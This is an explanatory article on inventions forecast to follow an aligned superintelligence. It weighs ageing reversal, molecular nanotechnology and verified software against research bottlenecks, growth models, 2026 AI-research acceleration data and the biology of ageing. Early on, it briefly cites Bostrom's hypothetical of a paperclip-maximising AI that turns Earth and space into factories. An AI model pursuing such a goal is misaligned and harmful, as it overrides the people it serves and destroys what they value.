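# Technologies that might follow an aligned superintelligence: ageing reversal, molecular nanotechnology and perfect software

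## What an aligned superintelligence is expected to invent

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and, more recently, the head of an AI company have argued that very advanced AI would do science and engineering much better than people can, and so would produce things that people have imagined for decades but failed to make. These forecasts often include treatments that reverse ageing, factories that assemble goods atom by atom, and computers that run copies of human minds.

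In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could do only one thing. The scientific community achieves what no single scientist could, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

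An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what the people it serves intend. Alignment adds little to what an AI can invent but affects how it uses its inventions. Bostrom's example of failure is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It would presumably master much advanced engineering in the process, but nobody would benefit. Bostrom also gives a reason to think that alignment would last once achieved. A machine with a definite top goal judges every option by how well it serves that goal. Replacing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the machine would have no reason to replace it. Bostrom grants that this reasoning may not apply to people, who have competing drives and may have no top goal.

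Whether anyone can align a superintelligence is in dispute. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that no human institution could reliably control one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a main target of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, regard disaster as almost certain. Predictions about what an aligned superintelligence would invent are all conditional on alignment succeeding. They still matter to the dispute because the case for running the risk depends on them. Bostrom's main calculation in favour of going ahead assumes rejuvenation medicine good enough for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years, and a smaller gain would justify only a smaller risk.

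### From the "last invention" to a list

The expectation goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

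Good attached to his famous phrase the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", an early form of the alignment condition. The proviso appears in Bookmate's excerpt from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the reference site History of Information, quotes the same passage but stops just before the proviso, which makes the phrase sound much more optimistic.

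Good's argument also does not show that new medicines or materials would arrive quickly. Its premise concerns intellectual activities, and an invention usually takes more than those, because somebody has to build the thing, test it and find out why it fails. If the premise is right, people would no longer need to do the thinking part of inventing, but the rest of the work would remain. Good was wrong about dates. As the entry *I. J. Good* on the site SuperintelligenceRecord notes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good was modest about what would come afterwards, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

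Bostrom was less reticent. The 2003 paper repeats the idea of a last invention and draws a consequence for every other field. A superintelligence would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so it would probably soon develop any technology that people can already foresee, along with many that nobody has thought of. Bostrom names eight:

- very powerful computers;
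- advanced weaponry, "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power";
- space travel, including von Neumann probes, which are interstellar craft that build copies of themselves;
- an end to ageing and disease;
- fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation;
- uploading, which means scanning a particular brain in minute detail and running the same structures on a computer, with memory and personality intact;
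- the revival of cryonics patients, people in frozen storage since their deaths;
- fully realistic virtual reality.

All eight depend on one technology. Bostrom introduces them as applications of "mature molecular manufacturing", the atom-by-atom construction that the engineer K. Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Anyone who doubts that Drexler's machines would work therefore has reason to doubt much of the list, at least by this route. The case for reversing ageing has since become less dependent on them. In 2003 Bostrom expected people to gain indefinite lifespans through uploading or through nanomedicine, meaning medical devices on the scale of molecules. The 2026 paper refers to biology and medicine in general, including regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and returning clogged arteries to a youthful state, and its argument does not require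 uploading.

Aguirre, who opposes building superintelligence, has compiled a similar list of what its pursuers hope for. It repeats cures for disease, the reversal of ageing, nanotechnology, uploads and space technology, and adds fusion power and genetic upgrades. Aguirre does not call these hopes absurd and thinks ageing reversal would plainly be good, but questions whether having it sooner is worth the danger.

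Bostrom's later work describes the upper limit of technology instead of listing particular inventions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) define technological maturity as a condition in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. They think superintelligence would speed up progress towards this condition, and that lifespans free of biological ageing would plausibly follow soon after superintelligence. They present these claims as assumptions and do not claim to offer sufficient evidence for them.

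In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes these technologies have arrived and asks what people would do all day in a world where human labour has no practical use and human nature is malleable. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, picks out two of its examples: tiny robots that exercise a person's body during sleep, and AI-directed brain editing that adds knowledge without study. *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book by the site ToSummarise, lists some limits that would remain, including physical limits and the scarcity of social status, which persists however rich everyone becomes.

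None of this is evidence that any particular technology is possible. A technologically mature civilisation has whatever technologies are feasible, so if the laws of nature rule out Drexler's factories, it won't have them. Finding out which technologies belong on the list requires examining each one separately.

### Ageing, matter and software

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a phrase from economics and proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence". These are how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. They depend on what a technology needs besides intelligence. A laboratory that is waiting for its mice to grow old, for example, gains little from more intelligence. A step that neither more thought nor more workers can shorten is called a serial bottleneck.

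Reversing ageing would mean returning an old body to the condition of a younger one, which is more than slowing its decline. One measure is the mortality hazard, the chance of dying per year at a given age. It rises steeply through adult life, and a treatment that truly reversed ageing should bring it back down. Waiting for experimental results is a bigger obstacle for ageing reversal than for the other technologies. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, observes that experiments on people often take years, or decades when the outcome is a long-term one. Drugs against ageing are especially slow to test because ageing itself takes decades.

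Molecular nanotechnology, which Bostrom calls "molecular manufacturing", is the proposed manufacture of objects, small or large, with every atom in a chosen place. It would rely on mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a machine holds the reacting molecules in position so that bonds form at chosen sites. Unlike tests of ageing reversal, its experiments do not require waiting for patients to grow old. But the engineering is hard, because someone must first build machines of a kind that does not yet exist, using tools far cruder than the machines themselves.

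A specification states exactly what a program must do, and formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets it. Perfect software is software with such a proof, for a specification that captures what its users want. Neither Bostrom nor Aguirre lists it, but it is a good test of what intelligence alone can do, because so little of the work needs a laboratory. An AI can write a program, attempt the proof and have a computer check the attempt, all inside a data centre. If intelligence alone can finish any technology quickly, it should be able to finish this one, although the AI may still have to ask users what they want.

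The other items on Bostrom's list combine these requirements. Mind uploading would take slow neuroscience research and new scanning machines as well as computing power. A self-copying probe depends more on manufacturing and reliable software than on astronautics.

Molecular nanotechnology could also make weapons, which raises the question of the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker spends. Bostrom and colleagues worry that superintelligence might lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device", perhaps a nanotechnological one, that is cheap and easy to build once invented, which would heavily favour attackers. In the 2026 paper, however, Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, which would favour defenders. *Deep Utopia* lists the balance among the technological unknowns, according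 to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Deep Utopia*.

### Possible, soon, or available

People who discuss what superintelligence will bring tend to treat three questions as one: whether physics allows a technology, how soon someone could develop it, and whether people would have access to it. A favourable answer to one tells us very little about the others.

Intelligence can discover what physics allows but cannot change it. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said that humanity could in principle reach most of the same capabilities without advanced AI, given unlimited time, for instance by writing a separate program for each intellectual task. In practice, he expects AI to be the route, because one system that can learn every task is much easier to build than a program for each.

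Opinions differ most on timing. According to The Independent, the world of *Deep Utopia* could be "years or millennia away". Amodei rejects both the idea that a very capable AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add hardly anything, and guesses that biology might see 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. That guess is about what Amodei calls "powerful AI", which resembles a large population of brilliant researchers and is less capable than a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so it is not an estimate of what a superintelligence could do.

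AI has moved quickly towards that lower bar. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 per cent reliability. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Part of the loop that Good described, in which machines help to design better machines, is therefore already running, though people still direct it. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

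A technology can work and still fail to reach people. Amodei concedes that social obstacles hold back many technically sound inventions, but he thinks medicine is an exception, because although drugs are slow to develop, people generally get to use them once they exist. Ownership is another obstacle, and alignment does not remove it, since a machine that faithfully serves a small group is aligned with that group. Bostrom named this in 2003 as a danger to guard against, but added that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would give anyone a very long and very good life. His argument is reasonable for medicines, which a superintelligence could presumably make in any quantity. It is weaker for land and for goods that people buy to outdo their neighbours, which The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* predicts will stay scarce.

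Governments might also withhold a technology. Aguirre classes nanotechnology, uploads and designer organisms as "double-edged" inventions, and says their sudden arrival would be extremely hard to manage. He puts ageing reversal among the inventions with hardly any downside. A government that agreed could license a rejuvenation drug but ban the nanofactory, a proposed machine that would make goods by mechanosynthesis, even if an AI had designed both at the same time.

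## How fast the inventions could come, and in what order

Amodei's guess is about biology, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar prediction about technology as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, they argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To convey the pace, they imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

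Their estimate comes from a model that economists use to explain how research drives growth, with AI added to the supply of researchers.

### The growth model

The core of the model is an idea production function, an equation that relates the speed of technological progress to the amount of research:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

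Economists call the effect behind λ "stepping on toes". People who do research at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds research up only about 30-fold. The effect behind β is called "fishing out", because people tend to make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones take more work. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers in the world grew about 20-fold, yet technology improved at a roughly constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4.

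With these values, technology grows steadily at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Human research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, so technology should improve by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. At that rate, the level of technology rises about 3.5-fold in a century.

To fit the same improvement into a decade, technology must advance ten times as fast. Research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because a tenfold increase would be partly lost to duplicated work ("stepping on toes"). It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent, because people and machines would be using up the easy discoveries ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40 per cent growth multiplies effort by about 29, and 21.5 × 29 is roughly 620, which is the source of the paper's figure of 600.

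Strictly, the equation requires somewhat more research effort. A century of 4 per cent growth multiplies effort by about 50, not 29, which raises the product to about 1,100. If effort grew smoothly, with no jump at the start, it would have to rise about 2,700-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 1,000 later in the paper. The differences hardly affect their argument, because they expect AI to supply far more effort than this.

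They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. The decade begins when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers combined. In early 2025, by their estimate, better algorithms and larger training runs were cutting the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability about tenfold a year. The computing power available to run it was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these trends would expand the AI workforce 25-fold a year.

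The conservative case assumes that limited power supply stops training runs from growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a factor of 10,000 over the decade, and the computing power for running AI doubles each year, a factor of 1,000. Together, these multiply research effort by ten million. (A later passage gives ten billion for this case, which does not match the paper's table.) The paper estimates numerically that this would deliver more than 300 years of progress in ten years, but an exact solution of the equation gives about 280.

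MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive case reaches a factor of 100 trillion. It depends on a software feedback loop, a version of Good's intelligence explosion that needs no new hardware. The loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. They put the chance of that at roughly even.

Moderate errors in the exponents would not close the gap between a few thousand and ten million. A more serious weakness is that S includes only thinking in this version of the model.

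### What thinking cannot replace

To judge the marginal returns to intelligence, Amodei names five factors that would limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace, and many experiments build on the result of the one before.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.
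- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. An aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computer needs to erase a bit.

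Most of these constraints loosen with time. An AI might develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, or design a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects intelligence to run into bottlenecks at first and later find ways round many of them, but never round physical laws.

A simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of a bottleneck on a single project. If s is the share of the work that nobody can speed up, and the rest goes k times faster, then

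speedup = 1/(s + (1−s)/k)

Suppose a ten-year project includes six years of waiting that can't be shortened, so s is 0.6. An AI that did the rest ten times faster would cut the other four years to about five months, and the project would take 6.4 years. Even with unlimited speed of thought, an AI would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times faster than the original ten.

| Share of fixed waiting | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
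|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

At 60 per cent, halving the waiting helps far more than making the AI another ten times faster. No single project can go ten times faster if waiting takes up more than a tenth of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for physical inputs, but their formula is more favourable to AI. They split research effort into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P (manual work and equipment), and set S = C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 reflects the share of research spending that goes on labour. If P never grew, a 620-fold rise in S would take about a 10,000-fold rise in C. They adopt that 10,000-fold allowance, which is still only a thousandth of their conservative figure of ten million.

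The two formulas differ on how far thought can substitute for laboratories. In C^0.7 × P^0.3, enough thought can make up for any shortage of laboratories, so the speed-up has no ceiling. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling is 1/s. Real research lies somewhere between, since scientists can redesign only some experiments to avoid a wait. In a footnote, the paper considers an intermediate case, prompted by a suggestion from the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that AI takes on the most easily divided work first, so additional AI researchers have less and less to do. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, about 13 times as fast. This calculation omits fishing out, which would lower the result, and the paper concedes that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". The headline conclusion therefore depends less on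 the size of the AI workforce than on how much research can be done in parallel.

Amodei thinks AIs could divide up much of the work in biology. He credits more than half of all progress in the field to roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. One of these is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which biologists adapted from a bacterial immune system. They had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of insight caused much of the delay, and that hundreds of similar discoveries remain to be made, most of them independent of one another.

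Scientists could pursue independent discoveries at the same time, so a field can advance faster than any one of its projects. But each project still has a minimum length. This explains why Amodei, in his essay, is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one, because some experiments have to follow others and few would work the first time.

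### The evidence from 2026

Mathematics requires almost no waiting, and software can check a finished proof. By December 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI has released results on long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including advances in geometry, cryptography and computational complexity. MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted in 2025 that progress would speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and less in drug development and high-energy physics. AI can help theoretical physicists in the same way as mathematicians, but someone still has to test the theories, as Amodei's accelerator example illustrates.

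Research on AI itself is mostly programming, but each idea needs a trial on expensive computers. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents finish research tasks without human help. In October the agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

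Uneven success of this kind creates bottlenecks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* points out that as agents take over the tasks they do well, the remaining tasks fill more of each researcher's day and could limit progress. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development".

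Figures from Anthropic allow a rough estimate of s. METR spent months investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic's AI has begun to improve at least twice as fast as it did at its best sustained rate before AI helped much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) says Anthropic's staff informally report that AI tools make them 12 times as productive. If k is 12 and the overall speedup is 2, s is about 45 per cent. O'Shei attributes the gap between these figures to the need for computer time, power and clean data to test each idea.

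Both numbers are uncertain. Staff may overrate their own productivity, the measure of progress comes from an internal Anthropic index, and METR's public report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the bottleneck formula would predict only a twofold gain in results from a twelvefold gain in labour. If s stayed at 45 per cent, even instant thinking would speed Anthropic up only 2.2 times. Cotra considers the opposite possibility, that the acceleration compounds, and notes that a naive extrapolation would then put superintelligence within a year. The outcome depends on whether better AI also reduces the computing each discovery takes.

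### Automated laboratories

Laboratory robots are beginning to take over physical experiments. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products, and an AI agent uses the results to propose the next round. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab runs these rounds about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots often cannot recover, and a graduate student has to log in and fix the fault. Speed has not guaranteed sound results either. In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported dozens of new materials in *Nature*, and the journal later corrected the paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new.

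Other laboratories have extended automation to biology and to unfamiliar tasks. In Shanghai, the AutoDNA system coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments, according to Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). Most automated laboratories can run only the procedures that engineers have set up. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that works out which equipment controls and robot skills a new experiment needs, develops them in simulation and then tries them on real machines. The team used it to make quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 small wells.

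That experiment also included eight hours at 60 °C. Robots can fill more wells or prepare the next batch in the meantime, but nobody can shorten the eight hours without changing the chemistry. This hardly slows work on quantum dots, since a laboratory could run two or three rounds in a day, but ageing research is held up far more when it has to wait for a mouse to grow old.

Google's automated biology laboratory illustrates why AI needs laboratory experiments. Zhang (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes a screening test in which Google's system appeared to have found better molecules. The system then added control samples, which showed that the molecules did not recognise their target. It changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and supervise the robots.

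### Objections, and ways round the waiting

The economist Tyler Cowen (2024), in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints limit progress more than Amodei allows. Others doubt that AI will improve itself explosively. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is making AI research much easier and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but denies that a runaway acceleration will follow. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical of recursive self-improvement. A further objection is that practical skills take practice. If AI has to learn laboratory or factory skills on the job, it can learn them only as fast as companies put it to work.

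MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fast progress in some fields can make up for slow progress in others. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to produce a century's worth of overall progress in a decade. This is a fair defence of their headline claim, but a treatment for ageing could still be slow to arrive. They also acknowledge a technical weakness in the argument. A sector that becomes far more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and its progress then counts for less in the total.

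If intelligence were abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to planning a single round of experiments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) includes a small test of this idea. An AI agent had to find the best conditions for making a dye by choosing which samples to measure from an archive of real results. It measured the best one on about its seventh try, compared with an average of 14.5 tries in random order. A superintelligence should need fewer tries than this agent, but it would still need at least one real experiment to confirm its answer.

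Researchers could also run many more experiments in parallel, which helps when they can list the options in advance. It helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and testing more mice at once doesn't make them age faster. Simulation can replace some experiments, but only where it models the physics or biology accurately, and accuracy is a serious limit for large groups of atoms. Robots can work through the night and remove the wait for skilled workers.

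These remedies shorten many of the waits on Amodei's list, and together they make a large acceleration in chemistry and materials quite plausible. They help much less with long experiments on living bodies, and they do almost nothing to speed up permission, except that a treatment with a large and obvious effect is easier to approve.

### The industrial explosion

A shortage of machines could also delay inventions, and more factories would relieve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to set off an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained rise in the rate at which industry expands. Today people have to run the machines, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled manual work, factories could produce more robots, power plants and factories without waiting for more people.

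One estimate of the possible speed is based on construction times. Leaving permits aside, a power plant or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If an automated factory could build another like itself in two years, and three quarters of all such factories did so, their number would grow by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

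Another estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000. It works almost around the clock, about five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year, so it brings in about $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year in running costs, it pays for itself in under six months, and its owner can then buy another.

The construction estimate is more reliable than the payback estimate because it starts from real building times, although mines, chip plants and power lines would have to expand just as fast. The payback estimate assumes a robot as capable as the worker it replaces, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of the general-purpose robots of the time to that of an extremely drunk person. It also values the robot's work at present wages, which would fall as millions of robots competed for the same jobs.

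Mass production should make humanoid robots cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total installed capacity. If robots followed the same pattern, raising production from about 10,000 a year to a billion would cut their cost by 97.5 per cent. People would have to help build the first robots, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to start gradually.

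Industrial growth could continue for a long time. People use only about 0.01 per cent as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and solar panels covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much as people use now. Heat would eventually limit energy use on Earth, even if the energy were clean. Fusion plants that produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Industry on that scale would have to move into space, where solar farms could collect more than a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives.

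### What would come first

If this reasoning is right, the order in which technologies arrive will depend more on what delays each one than on how impressive it is. Perfect software needs almost no laboratory work, so it could come well before a proven reversal of ageing.

Unlike both, fusion power would be delayed mainly by the time needed to build large test reactors, and then to license and build power plants. More intelligence could let engineers build fewer reactors before one works well, but each would still need a site, parts and money. Mind uploading would face most of the delays facing the other technologies. Amodei considers it almost certainly possible in principle, but expects technical and social obstacles to delay it beyond the first five to ten years of powerful AI.

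One invention can also bring another sooner. Cheap robots would speed up laboratory work, reactor building and space industry, and working nanofactories might do the same on a larger scale. The table's order is therefore a rough inference from present bottlenecks, and early success with robots or nanotechnology could make several of the later entries arrive sooner.

| Technology | Main wait | Other waits | Rough place in the order |
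|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Thought | Very little | Already under way |
| Perfect software | Thought | Users deciding what they want | Early |
| New materials and chemicals | Short experiments | Capital for large-scale production | Early |
| Robotics | Short experiments | Capital for factories; permission to work among people | Early to middle |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Short experiments, many of them in sequence | Thought; capital for new tools; permission | Middle, if physics allows it |
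| Fusion power | Capital | Experiments on large reactors; permission | Middle |
| Ageing reversal | Long experiments | Permission | Middle for first treatments, late for proof of long-term effects |
| Space industry | Capital | Robots; long journeys; permission under space law | Middle to late |
| Mind uploading | Long experiments | Thought; capital for scanners and computers; permission | Late |

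## How ageing might be reversed

Ageing is the gradual loss of function that makes a body more likely to fail each year. Many things go wrong in cells and tissues at once, and biologists still disagree about which of them cause the rest. The main approaches to reversing ageing differ considerably in what they try to repair.

López-Otín, Blasco and colleagues (2023), in *Hallmarks of aging*, sort the changes into twelve "hallmarks". Each hallmark must appear with age, and making it worse in experiments must speed up ageing. Easing it with treatment must also be able to slow, stop or reverse ageing, which the researchers consider the most decisive of the three tests.

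*The hallmarks of aging as a conceptual framework* (Tartiere, Freije and López-Otín, 2024) divides the hallmarks into three groups. Primary hallmarks are harmful from the start and set off the ageing process. Antagonistic hallmarks protect a young body but do harm once they become chronic. Integrative hallmarks appear when the body can no longer make up for the damage. For each hallmark, the table gives an example of an experiment that eased it, nearly always in mice.

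| Hallmark | What goes wrong | An experiment that eased it |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic instability (primary) | Mutations and breaks build up in DNA | Mice that made extra BubR1, a protein that checks cell division, lived longer |
| Telomere attrition (primary) | The protective ends of chromosomes shorten as cells divide | Mice with unusually long telomeres lived longer |
| Epigenetic alterations (primary) | The chemical marks that control which genes are active drift | Mice without a working Kat7 gene lived longer |
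| Loss of proteostasis (primary) | Cells make, fold and clear proteins less well | Male mice that received the protein HSP70 through the nose lived longer |
| Disabled macroautophagy (primary) | Cells recycle fewer of their worn-out parts | Mice that drank water with spermidine, a natural compound, lived longer |
| Deregulated nutrient-sensing (antagonistic) | Cells misjudge how much food is available | Mice on 30% less food lived 10–30% longer |
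| Mitochondrial dysfunction (antagonistic) | The structures that supply a cell's energy fail and leak harmful molecules | Elamipretide helped people with Barth syndrome, an inherited mitochondrial disease, to walk further |
| Cellular senescence (antagonistic) | Cells that have stopped dividing pile up | Two-year-old mice lived longer on drugs that kill such cells |
| Stem cell exhaustion (integrative) | Tissues lose the cells that renew them | Three reprogramming genes restored sight in old mice |
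| Altered intercellular communication (integrative) | Signals between cells, including those in the blood, change | Diluting the blood of old mice rejuvenated several tissues |
| Chronic inflammation (integrative) | The immune system stays mildly active all the time | Female mice lived longer after a drug blocked TNF-α, an inflammatory signal |
| Dysbiosis (integrative) | The mix of microbes in and on the body changes | Transplanted gut microbes lengthened the lives of mice with premature ageing |

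The list is a way of organising research, and López-Otín and colleagues call the classification inevitably arbitrary. It had nine entries in 2013. *New scientific insights on aging and longevity from global experts* reports that a 2025 update added social isolation and changes in the material between cells, bringing the total to 14.

Passing the three tests also does not prove that a hallmark drives normal ageing. A mouse with faulty DNA repair may die early of an illness that ordinary old mice never get. López-Otín and colleagues, for example, find no clear evidence that mutation at its normal rate causes ageing, even though a single cell in the lining of a healthy person's gullet may carry more than 2,000 mutations by middle age, and long-lived mammals accumulate them more slowly than short-lived ones.

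### Damage, lost instructions or a programme

According to *Applying deductive reasoning and the principles of particle physics to aging research*, scientists have not agreed on what the main mechanisms of ageing are, when it begins or whether it is programmed. They hold three broad, competing views, and each suggests a different kind of treatment.

The oldest view is that ageing is accumulated damage: mutations, misfolded proteins, waste that cells cannot digest, and chemical links that stiffen the tissue between cells. The biomedical theorist Aubrey de Grey founded a research programme called SENS on this view. Doctors would periodically remove or repair each kind of damage before it caused disease, without altering the body's chemistry. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* notes that supporters of SENS and of the hallmarks framework both believe ageing can be modified, but differ on how far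 and on whether it can be reversed.

A second view is that cells lose the instructions for using their genes. Nearly all the cells in a body share the same DNA, and chemical tags on the DNA and its packaging, called epigenetic marks, determine which genes each type of cell uses. David Sinclair, a geneticist at Harvard, thinks that these marks become scrambled with age and that a cell can recover the youthful pattern. *Methylation across the central dogma in health and diseases* describes this "information theory of ageing" as experimentally validated in mammals, which overstates the evidence. In the main experiment, published in 2023, Sinclair's group used an enzyme to cut the DNA of mice at places where the cells could repair it without causing mutations. The mice aged early, and genes that reprogram cells reversed some of the changes. James Timmons and Charles Brenner objected in 2024 that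 the experiment had not tested the theory, because cutting DNA can harm cells directly.

Others think ageing follows a genetic programme. *An Updated Overview on the Role of Small Molecules and Natural Compounds* describes versions in which the timer is the activity of certain genes, the release of hormones or the decline of the immune system. Some supporters suggest evolution favoured ageing because it limits population size. The usual objection is that an animal that did not follow the programme would leave more offspring than its neighbours, so the programme should disappear. Tartiere and colleagues also describe an intermediate theory, in which ageing results from flaws in the programme that builds the body. Genes that are useful for growth stay active in adulthood and cause harm that evolution never selected for.

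If ageing were a programme, a drug might switch it off. If it were mostly lost instructions, one treatment could improve many hallmarks at once. If it were mostly damage, doctors would need a separate repair for each type. Experiments so far suggest a mixture. Resetting gene activity restores more function than we would expect if ageing were only damage, but it does not correct mutations or bring back dead cells.

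### Whether reversal is physically possible

The second law of thermodynamics means that repairing the body requires energy, but it does not set an age at which repair must stop. The biologist Leonard Hayflick argued that ageing results from this law, by which disorder in an isolated system never decreases. A living body is not isolated, because it takes in food and gives off heat and waste, and it already uses some of the energy from food to repair itself.

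Reproduction gives the clearest evidence that living matter can become young again. Eggs and sperm belong to a line of cells that has continued for billions of years, yet babies are born young. Gladyshev (2022), in *Systems Aging and Rejuvenation*, describes a period of rejuvenation in the early embryo that ends at a "ground zero", from which the new organism starts to age. Some of this success comes from selection, since many damaged eggs and embryos die. But cloning shows that something in the egg can also reset old cells. In 2013 Teruhiko Wakayama's group in Japan reported that it had cloned a mouse from an adult body cell, then cloned the clone, and so on for 25 generations, and that the animals had normal lifespans. The resetting could not have corrected mutations in the cells, however.

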